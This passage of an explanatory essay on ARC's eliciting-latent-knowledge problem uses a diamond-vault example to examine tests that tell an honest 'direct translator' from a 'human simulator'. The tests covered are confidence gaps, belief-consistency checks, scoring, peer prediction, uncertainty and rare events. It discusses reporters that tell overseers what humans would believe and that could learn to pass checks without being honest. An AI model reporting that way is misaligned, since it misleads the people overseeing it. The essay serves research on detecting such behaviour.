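They concede that tampering and defence would not be independent, since the vault might have the resources for only one. They add that the simulator would still show the stronger negative correlation whenever people underestimate how likely safe-looking pictures are. That is true with their numbers but not in every case. Suppose X raised the predictor's probability of tampering to 25% and of a successful defence to 25%, and the two could never occur together. The direct translator would then correctly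 report a slightly stronger negative correlation than the simulator.

The example also assumes that the simulated person looks at each video in isolation. A real owner who saw the diamond survive on half of all nights with property X would soon suspect that X mattered, even without knowing how. If the simulator gave its imagined person this experience, that person's estimate of the chance of a safe-looking picture on those nights would rise towards 50%, and the odd correlation would shrink.

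### Beliefs before and after the picture

Someone who reasons consistently cannot expect new evidence to push a belief in a particular direction. If it is likely to raise the belief, they should have raised it already. The law of total probability states this precisely:

P(A) = Σₒ P(o) × P(A | o)

The belief before the evidence equals the average of the possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. In Jacobs's disease example, about 6% of tests are positive and raise the belief to 15%, while the rest lower it to 0.1%. The weighted average is 1%, the belief before the test.

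The direct translator satisfies this rule as long as the predictor does. It gives tampering a probability of 49% before the picture arrives. Afterwards it gives about 99% if the diamond looks safe and 0% if the diamond is visibly gone. The diamond looks safe on about half the nights, so the average probability afterwards is still 49%.

A simulated observer can break the rule. Suppose the reporter imitates a person who hasn't seen the outcome when answering beforehand, and a person who has seen it when answering afterwards. It gives tampering a probability of 1% beforehand, and either 50% or 0% afterwards, depending on whether the diamond looks safe. The diamond looks safe on about half of all nights, so the probabilities given afterwards average about 25%.

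| Question | Reporter | Before | If the diamond looks safe | If it has visibly gone | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering? | Direct translator | 49% | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| Tampering? | Simulated observer | 1% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Diamond safe? | Direct translator | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Diamond safe? | Simulated observer | 1% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The person's estimates are consistent, since they expected a safe-looking picture only 2% of the time, and 2% × 50% is the 1% they started with. The mismatch arises because the pictures appear at a rate that matches the predictor's probability rather than the person's. It would vanish if the reporter also answered the first question by simulating a person who had seen the outcome, as ARC's code does. Such a reporter would put tampering at 25% both before and after, and the error would show only in a comparison with the predictor's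 49%.

An economics theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) describes the direction of the shift. Anne and Bob start with different beliefs, and Bob then receives evidence. Under certain conditions, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's belief, on average, closer to her initial belief. Worthless evidence leaves his belief unchanged, while she expects evidence that fully reveals the truth to bring it, on average, exactly to her initial belief. Here the predictor is Anne, the simulated observer is Bob, and the evidence is a camera picture, which is only partly informative. The picture moves the observer's belief in tampering from 1% to an average of 25%, about halfway to the predictor's 49%.

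The theorem requires Anne and Bob to agree on what the evidence means. They agree on what it means for tampering, since both expect the diamond always to look safe if there was tampering and to have a 1% chance of looking safe otherwise. But if the diamond is gone, the predictor gives it a 49% chance of looking safe, while the observer gives it 1%, so they disagree on what the evidence means for the diamond itself. The observer and the predictor start in agreement about the diamond, at 1%, and disagree after seeing the picture. Better cameras could reduce the disagreement about tampering, but a picture that people misread can create a new disagreement.

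People follow the theory only roughly. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) asked participants to predict how new evidence would change another person's beliefs about factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants who shared the other person's starting belief expected no shift on average, as the rule requires. Those who disagreed expected evidence to bring the other person closer to their own view. More reliable evidence increased the expected shift only marginally, when it should have increased it substantially.

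Participants also updated their own beliefs less than they should have, and a faithful simulator would reproduce this. In the vault, a safe-looking picture should multiply the odds of tampering by 100, which takes the observer from 1% to about 50%. An observer who multiplied the odds by only 10 would end up at about 9%, and their average belief afterwards would be just under 5% instead of 25%. This observer would be inconsistent even by their own forecast, since a 2% chance of seeing a safe-looking picture times a 9% belief in tampering is only about 0.2%, well below the 1% they started with. Human errors in reasoning can therefore hide a shift caused by a poor forecast.

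Bayes' rule never moves a belief away from 0% or 100%, but participants in Agranov and Detkova's experiment who began completely certain revised their beliefs when evidence contradicted them. A simulated owner who had ruled out tampering might therefore still come to suspect it.

### Surprise and false confidence

In the original example, the safe-looking picture surprises the observer but does not mislead them very far, and they end up undecided between tampering and a successful defence. The result is much more dangerous if the observer puts the probability of tampering at 0.01% instead of 1%. The picture is then even more surprising, at 6.6 bits, but the observer considers a successful defence 100 times as likely as tampering. After seeing the picture, the observer is therefore 99% sure that the diamond is safe, while the predictor puts the probability that it is safe at about 2%.

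Averaged over all videos, a simulator of this observer gives a probability of about 50% that the diamond is safe and only about 0.5% that there was tampering. The direct translator's averages are 1% and 49%.

Surprise and false confidence can each occur without the other. The table adds two more observers. One trusts the vault, perhaps because they think the memory accesses are part of its locking routine, and gives it a 50% chance of stopping the robber. The other doubts the vault and gives it a 0.01% chance. The last column shows how much the picture changes each observer's belief that the diamond is safe, using the formula given earlier.

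| Who | Tampering, before | Successful defence, before | Surprisal if the diamond looks safe | Belief that it is safe, after | Change in that belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 49% | 1% | 1 bit | 2% | 0.005 bits |
| Original observer | 1% | 1% | 5.6 bits | 50% | 0.9 bits |
| Trusts the camera | 0.01% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 99% | 6.5 bits |
| Trusts the vault | 0.01% | 50% | 1 bit | over 99.9% | 5.6 bits |
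| Doubts the vault | 1% | 0.01% | 6.6 bits | 1% | 0.01 bits |

The observer who doubts the vault is as surprised as the one who trusts the camera, but then concludes, almost correctly, that someone has tampered with the picture. High surprisal therefore does not imply that a person will form a false belief.

By contrast, the observer who trusts the vault expects a safe-looking picture exactly as often as the predictor does, though for a different reason, so seeing one gives them only 1 bit of surprisal. Their confidence that the diamond is safe starts at 50% and still averages 50% after they see the camera's picture. The strange correlation also disappears, because k is 1. Yet this observer is almost certain that the diamond is safe in cases where the predictor is almost certain that it isn't. A reporter that simulated this observer would differ from a direct translator only in its answers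 about hidden facts: whether the diamond is safe, whether anyone tampered with the camera, and how far the picture changed those beliefs.

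## How a confidence gap could reveal a human simulator

Suppose the vault's owner wants to know whether a reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. The argument for examining its confidence makes five claims:

1. People and the predictor give some events different probabilities.
2. Someone can find out the predictor's probabilities for those events.
3. The reporter's stated confidence reflects the probability it has worked out.
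4. A direct translator's probabilities match the predictor's.
5. A human simulator's probabilities match people's.

If all five are true, a reporter that disagrees with the predictor and agrees with people is probably a human simulator.

The test works only on events that people and the predictor consider unequally likely. If both give a power cut a 2% chance, either kind of reporter will answer 2%. People and the predictor probably do disagree about some events, because people judge rare ones badly.

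Surprise alone is not evidence of simulation. If the predictor gives an event a 2% probability and the event happens, a direct translator shows the same 5.6 bits of surprisal as the predictor. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 2% of the events it gives that probability should happen. A reporter is suspect when it gives a 2% probability to events that the predictor gives 50%.

### Reading the predictor's probability

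The predictor's probabilities for observable events are fairly easy to estimate, because it is designed to forecast them. The owner could estimate the probability it gives to a blackout tonight by having it generate 1,000 videos and counting those that go black. If 200 do, the probability is about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Rare events need more videos, since one with a probability of 0.1% would appear only about once in 1,000.

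Counting doesn't work for hidden facts, because the videos don't show whether they are true. The predictor's state may imply a probability of tampering, but the reporter is the tool meant to read that state. Anyone who could reliably read that probability would already have a direct translator and wouldn't need the reporter they were testing. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode has the same limitation, because its function for estimating the predictor's probability of a statement queries the reporter.

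This is a serious problem for the argument because ARC's kind of simulator shows a gap only on hidden facts, where the owner has nothing to compare its answers with. The direct comparison therefore detects only a forecast simulator, whose answers also differ from the predictor's on observable events.

A *probe* is a small model trained to extract a particular piece of information from another model's internal activity, and it might be used to read hidden facts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a language model that forecasts news events, and the probes learned to estimate whether its answers would prove correct. But the training required questions with known outcomes. For a hidden fact, the labels would have to come from people, and the probe might learn only to predict what people believe.

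### Indirect routes to hidden facts

The owner can still look for inconsistencies in the reporter's answers. As the vault example showed, a simulated observer might give tampering a probability of 1% before the picture arrives and an average of 25% afterwards. To detect this gap, the owner needs the reporter's answers and how often each picture appears in the predictor's videos.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a similar test for language models. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, as a consistent reasoner's belief should. They fit a straight line to many changes of belief:

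change in belief = β₁ × (belief before) + β₀ + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score, which is zero for a consistent reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise further and those that start low tend to fall further. He et al. found positive slopes across many models and prompts, on questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Ordinary language models often fail this kind of test, so a failure does not show that a reporter is simulating a person.

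The slope also can't be calculated in the vault example if the reporter assigns tampering a 1% probability on every night with property X, because the starting belief never varies. The owner would have to look at the average change instead, which is 24 percentage points.

Random errors in the stated beliefs can also distort the slope. If one answer is too high by chance, the next will probably be lower, which makes the slope negative even if the underlying belief is consistent. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, corrects for this by using the belief from one step earlier, whose random error is separate.

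Another possibility is to wait until the hidden fact becomes observable. Suppose a guard will open the vault the next morning and tell the owner over a separate line whether the diamond is there. The owner first asks the reporter about the diamond using only today's forecast. The owner then runs the predictor a day further and counts how often the guard finds the diamond missing. If the diamond looks safe today, the simulator in the vault example considers it 50% likely to be safe, but the guard would find it missing in about 98% of the longer forecasts. (The reporter must not use the longer forecast, because a simulated person who had heard from the guard would also know the answer.)

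This works only if the tampering can't affect the guard or the line. Christiano's post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers a more ambitious version, in which AI helpers keep designing better observations. It's unclear whether better sensors would stay ahead of better ways to fool them, and people might not understand what the new readings meant. Christiano also finds it strange to have to build physical sensors to get information that a model already has.

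The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 contest proposals, describes two more comparisons. In the first, the predictor considers two situations that produce the same video. The diamond is safe in one, while in the other a robber has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator's answer should change. The owner doesn't need to know the predictor's probability for either situation, only that the predictor's state has changed in a way that matters to the diamond. That may be hard to establish, and a reporter could also vary its answers for no good reason.

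The second comparison uses a series of robberies. A robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a direct translator's confidence should barely change. A human simulator reports with certainty that the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth.

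A sudden jump is suspicious here because people designed the series and know how similar the attempts are. Finding such pairs automatically by looking for small changes in the predictor's state would be much harder. If that state consisted of sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would be a small change with a large effect on the truth, so a direct translator's answer should jump.

### Why a gap may only show poor translation

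Even where the owner can read the predictor's probability, a gap could come from how the reporter states its confidence. Some evidence suggests that capable models state their beliefs fairly well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, and tests how well one stated probability can replace them. For the best models, that one number gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. It was a much poorer substitute in weak models.

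But stated confidence can be useful and still be badly calibrated. When Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model stated 93% confidence, only 70% of its answers were correct, and at 75% confidence, only 44% were. Its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a probe on the same model. The probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, so the model's main fault was overconfidence. In another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the average differences were 28.7 points for stated confidence and 5.4 for the probe.

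Comparing stated confidence with the probe would have shown a large gap in both models, but exaggeration can explain such a gap without any imitation of a human observer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests another cause in its title. A model's stated confidence may depend more on how firmly it has settled on its answer than on whether the answer is right.

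Some questions also have no exact translation. In one of ARC's examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI system's model of the world contains viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, the system should probably answer that miasma was present, because a virus caused the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should answer that there was none. In less clear cases, the predictor may have no definite probability of "miasma" for a direct translator to match. The test should therefore use plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

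A gap therefore shows that the reporter's answer is a poor translation of the predictor's state, but it doesn't show why. To attribute the gap to human simulation, the owner also needs to know what people would have answered.

### Comparing the reporter with both the predictor and people

The owner should collect these human probabilities from people who have the same information as the simulated person. In a test for a forecast simulator, they should see only the video so far. In a test for a simulator of ARC's kind, they should watch whole videos generated by the predictor and give a probability after each one. The average of their answers is the probability the simulator would report, even about a hidden fact. In the vault example, that average would be 25% for tampering. The owner cannot measure what a direct translator would answer about a hidden fact.

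The result also depends on whom the owner asks. A simulator that reasons as well as human concepts allow might match a security expert with plenty of time but not a casual onlooker. The owner should ask several groups, because a reporter that doesn't match one group could still be simulating another.

With all three sets of probabilities for observable events, the owner could use a regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to another. No one appears to have published this regression for reporters, but the method is standard. It works best with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. This scale treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as large, whereas in percentage points it almost disappears. The equation is

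log-odds(reporter) = a + b × log-odds(predictor) + c × log-odds(people) + error

A perfect direct translator has b = 1 and c = 0, and a perfect forecast simulator has b = 0 and c = 1. Both have a = 0, where a is a general tendency to answer too high or too low.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Event | Predictor | People | Reporter A | Reporter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond looks safe, given property X | 50% | 2% | 50% | 5% |
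| Picture goes black after a flicker | 20% | 1% | 33% | 2% |
| Camera develops a much-publicised fault | 2% | 10% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Guard appears on time | 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| A delivery van blocks the view | 10% | 60% | 25% | 44% |

Reporter A is a direct translator that hedges. Its log-odds are always half the predictor's, so b = 0.5 and c = 0. Reporter B mostly follows people, with b = 0.25 and c = 0.75. An owner who looked only at the camera fault would probably mistake Reporter A for the human simulator, because its 12.5% is closer to people's 10% than Reporter B's 7% is. The regression can tell them apart because it uses all the events together.

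Real answers contain random errors, so the owner would need many more than five events, including some that people overestimate and some that they underestimate. If people and the predictor nearly always agree, the owner can't tell from the regression which of them the reporter is following. When people give an event zero probability, as most participants did with unseen prizes in the urn experiment, the log-odds are infinite, so the owner has to set some minimum probability.

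The more worrying problem is that people are often partly right. Suppose the owner estimates the predictor's probabilities from only 20 videos per event. These estimates are rough, and people's answers contain some information about the same events. The regression will then partly use people's answers to make up for the errors in the estimates, so c will be positive even for a perfect direct translator. Generating more videos or choosing events where people are confidently wrong reduces this false alarm.

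The regression also can't use observable events to catch the kind of simulator ARC describes. For hidden facts, the predictor's column in the table would be empty unless the owner could fill it from a later check, such as the guard's visit. Comparing the reporter only with people would not be enough, because a direct translator also agrees with people whenever they are right.

### What outcomes add

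When we can check whether an event happened, the outcome gives evidence about a predictor that doesn't depend on interpreting the predictor itself. The *logarithmic score* adds up the surprisal of each outcome under the forecaster's predictions, so lower totals are better. On average, forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

Suppose the diamond looks safe on half of all nights with property X, but a forecast simulator gives this a 2% chance every time. When the diamond looks safe, the simulator pays −log₂(0.02), or 5.64 bits. When it doesn't, the simulator pays −log₂(0.98), or 0.03 bits. Its average is

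0.5 × 5.64 + 0.5 × 0.03 ≈ 2.84 bits

A forecaster who gives 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit every night, and the simulator's expected loss is about 1.84 bits higher. Over ten independent nights the expected difference is about 18 bits, which corresponds to evidence of more than 300,000 to one in favour of 50% over 2%.

Scoring can also reveal ignorance that a calibration check would not. Over the 1,000 nights in the earlier log, the guard who had missed the connection between flickers and blackouts would receive a total penalty of about 94 bits and the other guard about 57, though both were perfectly calibrated. A reporter that imitated the first guard would also appear well calibrated, but it would score clearly worse than the second guard.

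The owner should score the predictor on the same nights. If the predictor's loss is 1 bit per night and the reporter's is 2.84, the reporter has failed to use information that the predictor had. If both losses are 2.84, the predictor may have been wrong as well, in which case a faithful translator would have repeated its mistake.

But the score doesn't show what caused a loss. A reporter that gave the safe-looking picture a 98% chance would lose the same 1.84 bits as one that gave it 2%, even though the first reporter was wrong in the opposite direction from people. The owner still needs the human probabilities to tell the two apart.

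### ARC's penalty for implausible answers

Christiano and colleagues' penalty for inconsistency works with hidden facts because it looks for odd patterns in a large number of answers. It has six steps:

1. Choose a quantity that people can describe in ordinary language, and list all its possible values.
2. Take a situation and a set of actions from the data, and draw one of the states that the predictor considers possible.
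3. Ask the reporter which value on the list best describes that state.
4. Repeat this many times, and turn the counts into a probability for each value.
5. Have a person judge how implausible it would be for a predictor and a direct translator to produce those probabilities.
6. Multiply that judgement by a chosen weight and add it to the reporter's training loss.

Choosing quantities at random would work but waste effort, so Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the quantities most likely to expose a bad reporter. They are mainly interested in conditional probabilities, such as the chance of tampering given property X.

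The quantity used to find the strange correlation between tampering and a successful defence would combine four yes-or-no facts: whether the plan has property X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. There are 16 possible combinations. The counts show whether the predictor predicts safe-looking pictures more often than people do, which determines whether to penalise a negative or a positive correlation.

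The method needs the predictor's probability only for whether the diamond *looks* safe, which is observable. It takes the probabilities of tampering and of safety from the reporter's answers. The method therefore avoids the main obstacle to comparing confidence directly, but it doesn't show that the correct probability of tampering was 49%.

The weakness of such checks is that a person decides what counts as implausible. The world may contain real patterns that look wrong to people, and the checks would penalize a direct translator for reporting them. Christiano and colleagues want the direct translator to receive the lowest possible penalty, but they think this would be difficult because people's understanding of the world has systematic errors. They also expect some reporters could learn to pass the checks without being honest.

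### Asking what a person would answer

The owner could also ask the reporter how likely it is that someone tampered with the camera, and what probability a person would give after watching the video. In the vault example, a direct translator that also understands people answers 49% and 25%, while a human simulator answers 25% to both questions. The owner doesn't need to read the predictor's state, and can check the second answer by asking real people.

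Research on combining the opinions of a crowd offers a precedent. The most popular answer to a question can be wrong. For example, many people will say yes if asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) have each person answer the question and predict how others will answer. For yes-or-no questions, a simple rule from their earlier work chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

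One of their examples shows why this can work. Suppose each person privately receives one hint. If the true answer is yes, 80% of the hints point to yes. If it is no, 70% still do. Everyone knows these rates and initially considers yes and no equally likely.

The true answer is no, but 70% of people receive the yes hint and vote yes, so yes wins the vote. By Bayes' rule, people with the yes hint should expect about 75% of the votes to be for yes, and people with the no hint should expect 74%. "No" gets 30% of the votes when people expected about 25%, so the rule of choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted correctly chooses "no". McCoy and Prelec report an earlier proof that votes alone, or even everyone's exact probabilities, are not always enough to identify the correct answer. Under certain conditions, votes together with predictions are enough.

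Even with a single reporter, a forecast of other people's answers can reveal knowledge that the main answer leaves out. But the proof doesn't carry over to this case, because it relies on a crowd of people with different information.

People's forecasts of others also depend on their own opinions. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half the students said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus for an experiment. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would do the same, while those who refused predicted 30%. A reporter that simulates one person might therefore expect other people's opinions to be similar to that person's, but not identical. A small difference between its two answers would not prove that it was a direct translator.

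In the post *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano had earlier proposed a model with two outputs that share most of their computation, one for a human's answer and one for the true answer. He wanted to influence which reporter training produces, rather than to test a finished one. A commenter asked why the two outputs wouldn't become identical, and Christiano replied that one part of the training objective could make them differ. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up post written after work with Christiano, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

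*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related approach, which involves training a language model conditioned on evaluators of varying quality, then prompting it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This approach also relies on the model separating what a fallible person would accept from what is true.

When a finished reporter gives matching answers to the two questions, this is suspicious only if people are wrong. The owner can create such cases by secretly staging tampering and confirming that real onlookers miss it. A direct translator should then give tampering a high probability and predict that a person would give it a low one. If both of the reporter's answers are low, it may be simulating the onlookers, or the predictor may also have failed to detect the tampering.

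## How the predictor's own uncertainty blurs the test

Comparing a reporter's confidence with the predictor's works best when the predictor is nearly sure of something that people get wrong. This condition often isn't met. The predictor may be uncertain, may have had few chances to learn the odds of a rare event, or may have learned them from human writing. Any of these can make a human simulator hard to detect, and some can make an honest reporter look like one.

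### A predictor that is unsure

Suppose the diamond looks safe and the predictor puts the probability of tampering at 50%. The direct translator answers 50%. A simulator of the original observer in the vault example gives the same answer, because that observer also considered tampering about 50% likely after seeing a safe-looking picture. Uncertainty also limits how far the predictor's estimate can differ from a person's. An estimate of 99% can differ by up to 99 points, but an estimate of 50% can differ by no more than 50.

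A single outcome rarely shows that one probability was a worse answer than another, so training gives the reporter little guidance about which probability to report. In Christiano and colleagues' sketch of the training code, people also ask only questions they think have an unambiguous answer.

Their remedy of sampling and counting relies on the more detailed predictor design mentioned earlier, a *variational autoencoder*. It represents what is happening in each observation as a list of numbers, z. The forecasting part and the part that receives the rest of the video each produce candidate values of z, and a third part turns a given z into a video. The training loss penalises poor forecasts of the video and large differences between the two sets of candidates. The reporter receives a question and a single z drawn at random, and answers for the situation that z describes. If 500 draws out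 of 1,000 describe a robber with a screen, a direct translator reports tampering 500 times, so the estimated probability of tampering is 50%.

Christiano and colleagues use the counts only to get probabilities, and the counts may still agree here, but the individual answers provide more information. Suppose the owner collects 100 states that all produce the same safe-looking video and asks a yes-or-no question about each state twice.

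| Reporter | Answers across the 100 states | Same answer the second time? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Tampering" for about 50 | Yes |
| Simulator that gives the person's best guess | The same for all 100 | Yes |
| Simulator that picks at random, using the person's 50% | "Tampering" for about 50 | About half the time |

A simulator that uses only the video and the actions can't consistently tell apart states that have the same video and actions. This is a version of the contest proposal in which two situations produce the same video, but here the situations are sampled from the predictor itself.

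The test works only if each state z determines whether there was tampering. The loss rewards a z for explaining the video, so z may omit a fact that leaves no trace in the video. Even a direct translator would then have to give an uncertain answer about a single z.

### Chance or ignorance

A forecast of 50% may mean that the event is random, like a coin toss, or that the predictor lacks a fact that would settle it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. Counting sampled states gives 50% in both cases.

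A direct translator should also answer 50% in both cases, so the comparison can be made without the distinction, but the owner needs it to interpret a gap. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that a lock will jam, and the reporter gives 95%. If jamming is random, the reporter's extra confidence is unfounded. But perhaps half the locks are defective, and the maker's name, visible in the video, shows which ones, but the predictor doesn't use it. People who label the easy cases would know which maker to distrust, and training on their labels would teach the reporter to correct the predictor. The gap would then come from better information rather than from copying a human mistake.

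In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) separate chance from ignorance by collecting two independent outcomes for each situation. The model predicts the first outcome, then sees it and predicts the second. They compare seeing the first outcome to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know the subject.

Suppose half the locks jam 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the predictor can't tell them apart. It correctly gives the first trial of any lock a 50% chance of jamming. If the lock jams, it is probably a bad one, and the chance that it jams again is

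(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 82%

If every lock jammed at random half the time, the first jam would reveal nothing and the second forecast would stay at 50%. The size of the change measures the ignorance:

V = P(jam) × [P(jam again | jam) − P(jam)] = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

Each lock's true probability is 0.4 away from the forecast of 0.5, and 0.4² is 0.16, which equals V. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem proves this relationship more generally. If a model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared distance between its forecasts and the true probabilities, among the situations it can't tell apart. The theorem makes no assumptions about the process that generates the outcomes. With only one outcome per situation, estimating that distance is in general impossible without such assumptions.

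A further theorem uses V to give a margin of error. For any fraction β, the true probability differs from the forecast by √(V/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. For example, if V is 0.0005 and β is 0.05, the true probability is within 10 percentage points of the forecast in at least 95% of cases. For the locks, V is so large that the margin covers every possible probability.

In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, to train models to predict what share of people would choose each label. The best model trained on pairs estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An *ensemble*, a common method that treats disagreement among several networks as a sign of ignorance, estimated 0.014 when its actual error was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, with the middle of each picture scrambled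 and more classes added, the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its error rose to 0.148. The paired method estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

Another experiment trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The model had not learned digit 2,506. When it saw one of its own guesses about that digit presented as an expert's answer, the probability it assigned to the same statement rose about tenfold. Across many digits, a large jump was a good sign that a statement was false, though the model's predictions about pairs of statements were not perfectly calibrated.

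The experiment most similar to the vault scenario had a model imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would have led it to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. With a limit on how much a planned path could gain from peeking, the model crossed when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it couldn't.

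An owner could use the method on locks or cameras by testing each one twice under the same conditions. But a particular robbery happens only once, and a hidden fact may have no recorded outcome. Other measures of ignorance don't need paired outcomes, but the standard one from information theory can't practically be estimated for models as large as language models, according to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026). The ensemble's failure is a reason to be careful about substituting such measures.

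### Unreliable odds for rare events

A predictor has the fewest examples of rare events, which are also the events people judge badly. More data helps slowly because a larger collection of text always contains new rare items that appear in it only once, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) reports that models tested on artificial languages with known true probabilities gave too little probability to valid sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to rare malformed ones.

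The test can still work when the predictor's probabilities are wrong, because it compares the reporter with the predictor and not with the truth. If the predictor puts the chance of a blackout at 0.2% when it is really 1.2%, a direct translator reports 0.2%. But the guard who has seen only uneventful nights might also say 0.2%. When the predictor makes the same mistake as people, a human simulator's answer also matches the predictor's, so the test can't tell it from a direct translator.

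Language models are an obvious candidate for a predictor of events in the world, but their probabilities can be rough even for ordinary quantities. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked six models, all from 2025 or earlier, to give probability distributions for 178 averages from health, salary and company-finance data, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' distributions were about as good as estimates based on five random records from the data. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the salary questions. Against estimates based on 30 records, it won on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively.

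All the models tended to overestimate, and their confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise reports that on prediction markets, leading models give probabilities higher than the observed frequencies.

More capable models can be worse at estimating the tails of a distribution, its extreme outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 language models forecast quantities such as a player's treasury in simulated strategy games. More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). They extrapolated rapid growth more aggressively, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth broke off. The same reversal appeared in 1,339 series of measles cases from 1928 to 1962, but not in influenza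 data, where outbreaks grew less explosively. In one forecast, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, then gave a median about seven million times too high.

When Merrill and colleagues scored the game forecasts only on whether a quantity would pass a single threshold, the reversal disappeared and the more capable models looked better. An owner who checked the predictor only on yes-or-no questions could therefore miss a serious fault in the tails of its forecasts.

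Weather forecasting shows that a predictor can give rare events accurate probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of heat records set over the world's land in 2022 with the number that forecasts implied. The ratio of actual to implied records, ideally 1, was about 0.97 for the AI model WeatherNext2 and 1.48 for a leading physics-based system, which predicted too few records. However, WeatherNext2 learned from a long history of physical data, and few vaults have a comparable record of robberies.

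The owner can calculate the same ratio for the vault's observable events. If the predictor's probabilities of camera failure add up to 8 over some period and 12 failures happen, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio helps the owner choose events on which the predictor is reliable. But the owner shouldn't correct the predictor's numbers before the comparison, since a direct translator would repeat the uncorrected ones.

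### How many cases a rare event needs

Even a well-calibrated predictor is hard to test on rare events, because each case says so little. Suppose a camera fault occurs on 0.1% of nights. The predictor has the right figure, while people put it at 0.01%. The formula given earlier for a change in belief also gives the average evidence in favour of the true figure from one night, with the true probability as p and the rival one as q:

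0.001 × log₂(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × log₂(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.002 bits

Collecting five bits of evidence (odds of 32 to 1) therefore takes about 2,500 nights, or nearly seven years. The table compares this with other pairs of probabilities.

| True probability | Rival probability | Average bits per case | Cases for 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1.84 | 3 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.041 | 123 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0020 | 2,470 |
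| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00097 | 5,170 |

These are averages, and when events are rare, luck can shift the result a lot. Each fault adds 3.3 bits of evidence for the higher probability, and each night without one subtracts 0.0013. In 2,500 nights the owner should expect two or three faults, but there is a 29% chance of one or none. One fault would leave the evidence almost exactly balanced, and none would favour the lower, wrong probability by about 3 bits.

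The same arithmetic applies when the owner estimates the reporter's confidence by counting its answers about sampled states. Distinguishing a confidence of 0.1% from one of 0.01% takes thousands of samples, and estimating a probability of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes 25,000.

Generated videos are at least easier to get than recordings of real nights, and one way to need fewer of them is *importance sampling*. The owner generates more of the situations in which the event is likely, then gives each result from them less weight to compensate. Suppose the fault happens only in thunderstorms, which occur on 1% of nights. The owner makes 500 of 1,000 videos stormy, and 20 of those show the fault. Storms are 50 times as common in the videos as on real nights, so each fault counts as one fiftieth, and the estimate is 20/50 in 1,000, or 0.04%. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 videos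 would probably have produced no faults at all.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on small language models for the Alignment Research Center. They used about 4 billion runs to measure the probabilities of outputs that occur between once in a billion and once in 100,000 runs, then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate. A second method, which fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to cases too rare to sample, was less accurate but still beat ordinary sampling, which would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

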